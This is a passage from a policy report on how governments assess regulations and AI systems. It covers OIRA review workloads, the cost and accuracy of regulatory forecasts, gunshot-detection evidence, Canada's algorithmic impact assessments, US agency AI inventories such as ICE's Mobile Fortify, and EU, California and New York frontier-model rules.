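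People who want a bigger OIRA often cite this contrast, but the number of rules it reviews has fallen much faster than its staff. President Reagan's 1981 order required most agencies to send it almost every rule, and during the 1980s it reviewed between 2,000 and 3,000 a year. Since 1993 it has reviewed only significant rules. The recent caseload figures below come from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* and cover calendar years, while the staff figures cover fiscal years.

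| Year | OIRA staff | Rules reviewed | Reviews per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 60 to 90 | 2,000 to 3,000 a year | About 30 |
| 2020 | 52 | 669 | 13 |
| 2021 | 54 | 503 | 9 |
| 2024 | 58 (estimate) | 554 | 10 |
| 2025 | 58 (estimate) | 449 | 8 |

The average of eight reviews a year understates the workload of the staff who review rules, because many of their colleagues do other work. OIRA also oversees federal statistics, privacy policy and government paperwork, and can have more than 1,000 requests to collect information under review at once. A January 2025 staff directory consulted by the Congressional Research Service listed 62 people, only about 21 of them in the three branches that cover subjects such as health, transport and the environment. If those 21 did all the regulatory reviews in 2025, each handled an average of about 21 rules, including four or five large enough to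 need a full analysis.

That is a heavy load for someone who must also collect comments from other agencies and keep each rule in line with the president's policies, though it is much lighter than what San Diego's volunteers faced. The load will probably grow as independent agencies start submitting their rules.

According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, OIRA reviews typically take about two and a half months, longer than in the early 1990s, when OIRA reviewed far more rules. The real time is even longer in some cases, because OIRA looks at certain drafts informally before agencies formally submit them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* explains.

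### The price of an analysis

In *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Barbara Johnson and Carl Muehlmann (1997) collected the costs of 85 analyses from six offices in four agencies, mostly from 1990 to 1996. The average cost was $570,000 and the median $270,000, in 1995 dollars, and costs ranged from $14,000 to more than $6 million. An analysis took three years on average, though one took six weeks and another more than 12 years.

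Consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since 1995, so the same work would now cost about $1.2 million on average. This estimate is rough because computing has become cheaper and some analyses have become more elaborate. The original figures were also rough, because none of the agencies kept separate accounts for each analysis and the totals excluded some supporting work, such as engineering studies and risk assessments.

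A $570,000 analysis is a small expense for a big federal rule. If the rule imposes costs of $100 million a year, saving 1% of one year's cost would be enough for the analysis to pay for itself. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed a much better return in 1987, when it estimated that 15 analyses cost about $10 million and expected them to improve its rules by $10 billion. The agency was evaluating its own analyses, and the $10 billion was a forecast.

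Seattle's expansion of its police cameras was to cost about $1 million. At today's prices, the median cost of a federal analysis is more than half that amount. A city can hardly afford such a study for every tool, so cities have good reason to share studies or reserve them for the technologies that matter most.

### Whether better analyses survive in court

A higher score is useful only if it leads to better results, and the evidence on regulations themselves is discouraging. Ellig and Fike cite Robert Hahn's finding that rules did not become more cost-effective after OIRA was created, and a study by Scott Farrow in which the cost per life saved made almost no difference to whether OIRA rejected a rule. Rules do change during review, but other researchers found that they changed more when interest groups had met OIRA's staff, so the changes may reflect lobbying more than analysis.

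*Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) looked at a different outcome, whether a rule survived in court. It covered 126 large rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later made final. For 23 of them (18%), a court had struck down at least one section of the regulations the rule added or changed.

The quality of an agency's analysis made no clear difference on its own to how a rule fared in court. It mattered only for the 53 rules where the agency had explained how the analysis affected its decisions. For those rules, one extra point on the Report Card's 20-point scale was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point lower chance that a court would strike down part of the rule, and an improvement of one standard deviation (2.8 points) with a 10.5-percentage-point lower chance.

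This makes sense if judges mostly look at the analysis when the agency has relied on it. Ellig had thought this gave agencies a reason not to explain how they used the analysis. For most rules, Carrigan and colleagues found no clear extra risk in explaining it, except when the analysis was very poor, with a score of 5 or less.

The result gives some support to the view that courts can tell a serious justification from an empty one, contrary to what Edelman's work on employers suggests. But it is far from conclusive. The regression has about as many explanatory variables as there were rules that lost in court, so its estimates could change a lot if researchers added or removed a variable. The outcome also combines rules that won their cases with rules nobody challenged. Agencies might write better analyses for rules with broad support, and those rules would attract fewer lawsuits regardless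 of the analysis.

Judges ask whether the agency acted lawfully and gave reasons, so a rule can survive in court and still do more harm than good. The sample also excludes rules that agencies never finished. If poor analyses led agencies to give up on the worst rules before anyone could sue, the sample would understate how much the quality of analysis matters.

### Regulatory forecasts and what happened

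A more direct test is to compare an agency's forecast with what happened. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a 2000 article by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, does this for the costs of 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The other forecasts were about right or impossible to classify.

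The rules cost less than expected, largely because they did less than the agencies had forecast. Total cost is the cost of each unit of pollution control, or each safety device, multiplied by the quantity. For ordinary rules, the agencies overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. They more often got the quantity wrong, because some firms had already made the change and others never complied.

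Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $100,000 each on filters, for a total of $100 million, and values the cleaner air at $150 million. If only 700 factories install a filter because of the rule, the cost falls to $70 million and the benefit to $105 million. The agency overestimated the cost by $30 million, but the ratio of benefit to cost is still 1.5, and the net benefit is $35 million instead of $50 million. This example assumes that the agency correctly forecast the cost per factory. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, agencies consistently overestimated unit costs, partly because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

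In its 2005 report to Congress, the Office of Management and Budget compared forecasts of benefits and costs with later estimates for 47 federal rules that had both. It counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the later estimate. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was accurate for 11 rules, too high for 22 and too low for 14. Agencies had overestimated both benefits and costs, but benefits more often.

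We would expect errors in that direction if sponsors write justifications to win approval. But the imbalance is modest, and the budget office used whatever studies it could find rather than a random sample. Harrington re-examined this evidence in 2006 and concluded that forecasts of the ratio were too high about as often as they were too low. Large errors were common in both reviews, but the reviews differ on whether those errors favour the agency.

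Environmental impact statements are harder to check because many of their forecasts are vague. In a 1987 study, Paul Culhane and his colleagues compared 239 forecasts from 29 American statements with what had happened at the sites. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third could be called close to the outcome without qualification. Most were too imprecise to judge firmly. If a statement predicts "some increase" in a river's sediment, almost any increase will match the forecast, so nobody can say whether the agency was too optimistic. This vagueness fits Bardach and Pugliaresi's account of defensive writing.

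### Gunshot microphones

Gunshot detection is among the most thoroughly tested police technologies. Microphones on roofs and lamp posts pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from, and the vendor's staff listen to the recording before alerting the police. Supporters of ShotSpotter, the best-known system, promised faster responses, more evidence and arrests, and eventually fewer shootings.

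Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9%. The company advertised an accuracy of 97%, but it relied on police departments to report its mistakes, so an alert that led officers to an empty street counted as correct unless they reported it. The inspector general's figure can miss real gunfire, because a gunman can fire and leave before officers arrive, and they may not find the cartridge cases.

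Neither figure shows whether the system reduces violence. For that, researchers have compared places with and without it:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doucette and colleagues, 2021 | 68 large urban counties, 1999–2016 | No significant effect on gun homicides or arrests |
| Mares and Blackburn, 2021 | St Louis neighbourhoods with and without sensors | No fall in gun crime; fewer calls from residents |
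| Piza and colleagues, 2024 | Kansas City areas with and without sensors | More ballistic evidence; no more cases solved |

The county study is the weakest of these, because sensors usually cover only a few square miles and a local effect could disappear in a county's total. But the neighbourhood comparisons don't have that problem, and they also failed to find the benefits that mattered most. The microphones alerted police to gunfire that nobody had reported and helped them collect more cartridge cases, as their makers said they would, but this did not lead to more arrests or fewer shootings.

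Few people had predicted that the system would also slow the response to urgent emergency calls. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied its spread across Chicago's police districts and found that officers took about two minutes longer to reach the scene of these calls once it was in use. The delay arose because officers were busy answering alerts. It was longer when fewer officers were on duty, which supports that explanation. An impact report that considered only the contract price and the privacy of people near the microphones would have missed the delay.

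Chicago kept the system for three years after the inspector general's report. It switched the microphones off in September 2024 because Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised to do so in his campaign. As with Seattle's camera pause, politicians could cite the evidence, but an election did more to change the policy.

### Why so few forecasts are checked

Checking a forecast seldom helps the agency that made it, because finding an error gives opponents an argument and finding none changes nothing. The officials who wrote the forecast have often moved to other jobs by the time there are results. Ellig and Fike found that agencies made better plans for checking a rule later when the rule came from a review that Congress had required, which suggests that agencies respond to an obligation even if they rarely check their forecasts voluntarily.

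The work is also difficult because someone has to collect figures before the project begins and choose a comparison that shows what would have happened without it. A police department that installs cameras across the whole city at once loses its comparison group. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies also need approval from OIRA to ask ten or more firms the same questions, such as what a rule actually cost them. OIRA approves most such requests, but the requirement gives an agency with little interest in the answer another reason not to ask.

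Forecasts that people check can look too optimistic even when the analysts were unbiased, because agencies choose projects with favorable forecasts. Suppose 100 projects would each bring benefits exactly equal to their costs. Honest analysts overestimate the net benefit of half of them by $10 million and underestimate the other half by the same amount. The agency goes ahead with the 50 that look good. A later check will show that all 50 forecasts were too high, but the 50 underestimates can't be checked because those projects never happened. This selection could explain some of the optimism in the budget office's 47 cases.

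Dropped projects are missing from the other studies as well. All of Ellig and Fike's 71 rules had cleared OIRA, so their sample excludes any rule that OIRA blocked because its analysis was hopeless, and their figures may understate what review achieves. Johnson and Muehlmann note that agencies never publish some analyses because they abandon the rule. Those analyses could be the most useful of all if they persuaded an agency to stop, or a waste of money if the agency stopped for another reason. Seattle's mayor dropped the city's gunshot microphones in 2024 over their cost, so the city's forecast for them can't be checked against results.

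## Impact assessments for governments' own AI

City surveillance ordinances cover AI only when it is part of a surveillance tool. Some national governments have broader rules that require their own agencies to assess an AI system before using it in important decisions. Canada adopted its rule in 2019 and the United States in 2024. The European Union has passed one that does not apply yet.

### Canada's questionnaire

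The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts into production any system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, which would include decisions on visa applications or benefit claims.

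The assessment is an online questionnaire that the department fills in about its own project when design begins and again before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw score of up to 169 points, including up to 55 for data and 52 for impact on people and the environment. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, and the department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of them (62 points). The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels.

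The table lists the main duties at each level in the directive as it stood in April 2024. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, has since amended the directive.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little impact) | 0–25% | None | None | The system may make it | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may make it | None |
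| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | Description of how the system works | A person must make it | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | Description of how the system works | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. It can then make final decisions without a person, and the head of the department no longer has to approve it. With 61 points or fewer, the score would stay at 90 and the system would remain at Level III.

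The weighting also means that a system with the maximum score in every area except data, where it scored zero, would have 114 points (67%) and could not reach Level IV. The instructions tell staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question, not knowing makes a system look safer. If the department in the example had no mitigation discount but could not answer questions worth six points, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and it would again be at Level II.

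The directive is closer to a duty to analyse than to a justification requirement. Departments explain why they want to automate a decision and what benefits they expect, but the score measures risk, and nobody has to conclude that the benefits outweigh it. A high score brings more safeguards and, at the top level, a decision by ministers.

A published example shows how little the lowest level requires. Canada's employment department uses machine learning to find Employment Insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing, so that staff can work on other claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for this system, which puts it at Level I, where neither peer review nor notice to claimants is required. As a safeguard, officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But a claimant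 whom the system has wrongly passed over has little reason to ask, since nobody has to tell them that a system was involved.

### Eighteen assessments and 409 systems

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation in 2024, reported that departments had published only 18 impact assessments. In November 2025 the government released its first federal AI register, which listed 409 systems.

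The two figures are more than a year apart, and many of the 409 systems fall outside the directive because they only translate, search or summarise documents, so the figures do not show that departments had assessed 4% of their AI. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry and found that 44% of the systems were still in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. They classed 86% as internal tools, but this does not determine whether the directive applies. For example, an officer deciding whether an employer may hire a foreign worker uses an internal tool that highlights the "essential details" of the application.

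The fields that Das and colleagues list, such as vendor, data sources and expected results, do not include an impact level, so the register is not much help in finding missing assessments. The government also assembled the register from existing sources, including the published assessments, so a system that a department had never documented could easily be missing from both. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the required assessments were on the government's portal.

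There is little evidence on the quality of the assessments. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments ran the early ones and that nearly half of those published concerned the immigration department. Tax and benefits officials also make a great many decisions, so this concentration may mean that other departments were slower to file. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. People who want to object to a system can make little use of an unpublished peer review or an assessment published after launch.

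Das and colleagues studied the register's descriptions rather than the assessments, and found that many entries included nothing about error. Systems that classify or summarise always make some mistakes, yet some entries for them described only speed and convenience. Almost a quarter of entries did not specify the system's data, and few explained how staff learned to recognise a wrong answer. The researchers coded the text by interpretation and did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so their broader claims about what the register conceals are open to argument. Others can more easily check which entries lack data descriptions.

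### The two American memoranda

In March 2024 the Biden administration issued OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10. It set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, including testing and an impact assessment. It also came close to requiring justification, since agencies were to use such AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt the practices, but OMB gave them an extra year for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies said they needed more time for tasks including independent evaluations and impact assessments.

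The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo keeps most of the practices and merges the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, or access to jobs, credit and public services.

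Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use. An agency without access to the underlying model can query the system and observe the results, or send test data to the vendor. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and potential effects on privacy and civil liberties. The assessment must support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and compare it with how the agency already does the job, much like the baseline in a regulatory impact analysis. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer appeals.

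The 2025 memo does not require benefits to outweigh risks. An official who reads an unfavourable assessment can sign it and proceed, though the agency must stop using the AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risks. This standard is formally weaker than the 2024 one, but the difference may be small in practice because under both memos the agency judges its own AI.

An agency can avoid some or all of these duties in three ways:

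- The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement. An official can overrule the presumption in writing if the output is not a principal basis for any such decision.
- Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

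Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document compliance or stop using the AI. For uses that already had an extension under the first memo, the new deadline was about 16 months after the original one. The rules do not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

### What happened at the deadline

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) finds that 445 of them, about 12%, are high-impact, and that agencies exempted another 110 they had presumed to be high-impact.

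FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April 2026 how they had complied (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory only in late July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. The table combines these reports with the earlier extensions.

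| Outcome | Uses | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Given a one-year extension under the 2024 memo | 206 | All |
| Presumed high-impact, then exempted | 110 | All |
| Deployed, with every compliance field filled in | 90 | Veterans Affairs |
| Rolled back to pre-deployment or retired | 4 | Veterans Affairs |
| High-impact use retired | 4 | DHS (3), State (1) |
| Downgraded from high-impact | At least 5 | Energy (2), DHS (at least 2), Environmental Protection Agency (1) |
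| Moved back to a pilot | 1 | DHS |
| Requirement waived | 1 | Energy |

These figures do not give a compliance rate. When FedScoop checked in April, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, and Health and Human Services had posted no update either. Some agencies that reported success had gaps. NASA, for example, said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.

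The deadline probably did stop some uses. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE had used the score since February 2019 and may have dropped it for other reasons, such as poor predictions. ICE also retired an AI tool for screening job applicants' CVs, which it had begun using in January 2026 before finishing the tests and impact assessment. It may never have completed the assessment.

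Downgrades are harder to interpret. The two at the Department of Energy were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and an office assistant is plausibly not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier reporting on safeguards. ICE did much the same when it moved a licence plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to a pilot. All of that tool's safeguards had been listed as in progress.

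FedScoop found only one waiver, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and recertify them every year, so an agency that wants relief from the requirements has little reason to request one when it can decide that the use is not high-impact.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE agents use to identify people in the field. An agent photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app returns possible matches from government databases. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE has used it since 20 May 2025.

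Agents began using the app eight months before DHS published its inventory in January 2026, in which ICE still listed the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as in progress. ICE had not finished a monitoring plan, fail-safe or appeal process either. Under potential impacts, it wrote only that it would identify them during the assessment.

The memo requires an assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", and ICE launched the app 47 days after the memo came out. ICE might reply that the memo gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. The extra year makes sense for tools that agencies were already using, but if it applied to new ones, an agency could have deployed them before doing the required testing.

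The gap is worse because two agencies share responsibility for the app. CBP owns the face-matching models, and ICE stated that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. Under the memo, not owning the models doesn't excuse ICE, since it could have tested the app by running photographs of known people through it and counting the errors. Such a test would have been particularly useful because agents photograph people on the street, in poor light and at odd angles, and a false match could lead them to detain the wrong person.

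ICE lists faster, more efficient identification as the app's expected benefit. It gives no figure for the time saved or for how often agents misidentified people before they had the app, so the inventory contains nothing a reader could weigh against the harm.

ICE had also not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, according to a November 2025 coalition letter from the campaign group EPIC (2025). The letter cited an internal DHS document that concluded the app needed one.

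Agents were still using the app in April despite that month's deadline, FedScoop reported, and DHS had posted no update. In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a DHS document with plans to issue the technology to local police. By late July, 14 months after the launch, DHS had generally filled in the missing safeguard sections of its inventory. To act on the finished assessment of Mobile Fortify, ICE would have to withdraw or change a tool that its agents rely on. Seattle's and California's experience suggests that this is much harder than not starting to use one.

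### Europe's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk AI systems. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to some uses in banking and insurance. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including many in policing, migration, education, employment and welfare benefits.

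The body must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also say how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It then sends the results on a standard template to a national supervisory authority, which does not have to approve them. The article does not require the body to decide whether the benefits justify the harms, so this too is a duty to analyse.

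Nobody has to comply with Article 27 yet. It was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). For systems already in use, the Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. An authority planning to buy a high-risk system therefore has some reason to do so before December 2027.

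The Omnibus kept the assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it, but lets authorities refer to the data protection impact assessments they already write under privacy law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that authorities could use this as a shortcut. The concern is reasonable, because a system can store data securely and use it lawfully while wrongly refusing benefits to disabled applicants, and an official who copies from the data protection assessment could miss the problem. But describing the same system twice doesn't protect anyone either. Much will depend on the official template, which the European Commission was still preparing in November 2025.

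### Inventories that agencies write about themselves

An inventory is useful for learning that a system exists. Members of Congress and journalists could question ICE about Mobile Fortify's missing tests partly because ICE had admitted in a public list that they were missing. Inventory totals are much less reliable, for example as a measure of how fast federal AI is growing. Government Executive compares 3,611 uses in 2025 with 1,757 in 2024, an increase of 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives about 2,133 for 2024, which makes the increase 69%. The two years also aren't quite comparable, because under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) agencies no longer individually list many uses of off-the-shelf products unless they are high-impact.

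The count of high-impact uses depends on how agencies interpret "a principal basis". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that it had presumed were high-impact. DHS therefore exempted 47% of the uses in those two groups. Subtracting its figures from the government-wide totals gives about 14% for the other agencies. DHS does a lot of law enforcement, where the presumption is broad and probably covers more harmless tools, but a gap that large still needs an explanation.

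One of the exempted tools is ELITE, which the data company Palantir makes to help ICE officers extract information from records. DHS reasoned that the tool's output is "limited to normalized address data" and so is not a principal basis for any significant decision. But even if an address doesn't determine whom ICE wants to arrest, it determines which home officers go to, and a wrong address could send them to a stranger's home.

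Just Security, a law and policy journal, found the same narrow reading under the earlier rules. DHS had decided that a CBP system for spotting people at the border did not affect rights because an agent reviewed its output before acting. As the article points out, "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, and a decision can have more than one. The 2025 memo says explicitly that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, DHS first classed 33% of its AI uses in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, then about 20% after downgrading several immigration tools.

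Outside audits have checked some of this, but mostly the easier parts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that most agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'* (2024) describes the GAO's later finding that DHS did not verify whether the systems on its list were AI. In February 2026, the GAO concluded that DHS's new inventory contained the required information, though an audit of this kind counts a field as complete even if it reads "in-progress". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries still reveal little about how well the immigration tools perform.

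The public inventory omits some systems and is late to record the deployment of others. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* describes a report according to which DHS kept more than 60 uses on an unpublished internal list. ICE began using a translation tool for immigration interviews in June 2025, but in January 2026 the public inventory still described it as not yet deployed.

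Readers can learn more by comparing successive versions of an inventory than from any single version. The July file leaves the safeguard fields blank for both CBP's traveller identity tool and ICE's licence plate tool. Anyone who saved the January file can see that CBP had reported safeguards for its tool and that ICE had never finished them for its own.

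## What AI developers must show before release

An agency can be asked to justify one use of AI at a time, such as identifying people on the street, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, sell them for thousands of uses that nobody could list in advance. Rules for these developers have applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Six American companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. None of these four arrangements requires a developer to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms.

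### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It puts most of the duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A large developer writes two documents. The first, a frontier AI framework, describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. It covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before deciding to release a model. The second is a transparency report, which the company must publish by the time it releases the model. It summarises the company's risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

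SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis of the bill that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A framework with very high thresholds is therefore as lawful as a cautious one. SB 53 is a disclosure law, but it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

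A developer has to justify in writing only changes to its framework and any passages it removes from the published documents. It has 30 days to publish a changed framework, so on a literal reading it could release a model under new rules before the public had seen them. Anthropic made a large change to its policy in February 2026. *Time* reported that the company had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic said that such a promise made little sense for one company while its competitors pressed ahead. That may be true, but the change shows how easily a developer can replace the standard that SB 53 holds it to.

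The law also covers only some kinds of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a model helped criminals defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could leave this risk out of its assessment because the losses would not come from a single incident. The law does not cover diffuse harms, which cities have struggled to value.

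Nobody outside the company has to review the transparency report before release. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

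*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this, because it gives no official a routine duty to check whether a developer's report is true. New York City's inspector general could at least ask the police for the study behind a claim about facial recognition. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

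### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a standard for release by prohibiting large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law and removed the prohibition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments also removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, developers must still publish safety plans, but they no longer have to do so before releasing a model.

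Hochul signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's duties resemble California's, and the $500 million revenue threshold is identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts.

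New York's law is stronger than California's in two respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The office can write rules, and according to the law firm Davis Polk, it will enforce some provisions while the attorney general enforces others. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight.

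A permanent staff could considerably improve review capacity. For example, if the office required every developer to report its tests in the same format, staff could compare companies and notice when one had left something out. But they would still have no power to refuse a release, and it is too early to know how demanding their rules will be.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft.

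These duties are broad, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

The safety and security chapter comes closer to a release standard than anything in the American laws. A company first decides how much of each systemic risk it would accept, usually by describing capability tiers, and adds a margin for error. It may release the model only if it concludes the risks are acceptable. It explains that conclusion in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or has looked for qualified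 evaluators and found none.

The company decides how much risk is acceptable but must defend that decision to a regulator. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

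An acceptable-risk standard can give different results from a harm-benefit test. Suppose one model would greatly speed up medical research and another would mainly write advertisements, and both carry the same small risk of helping someone make a weapon. Under the code, both pass or both fail. A council applying Berkeley's ordinance might approve the first and refuse the second. Predictions of enormous benefits are very easy to make, and the code has the advantage that a company cannot use them to excuse a serious risk. The code's disadvantage is that nobody has to explain why a model is worth any risk.

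### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

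- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

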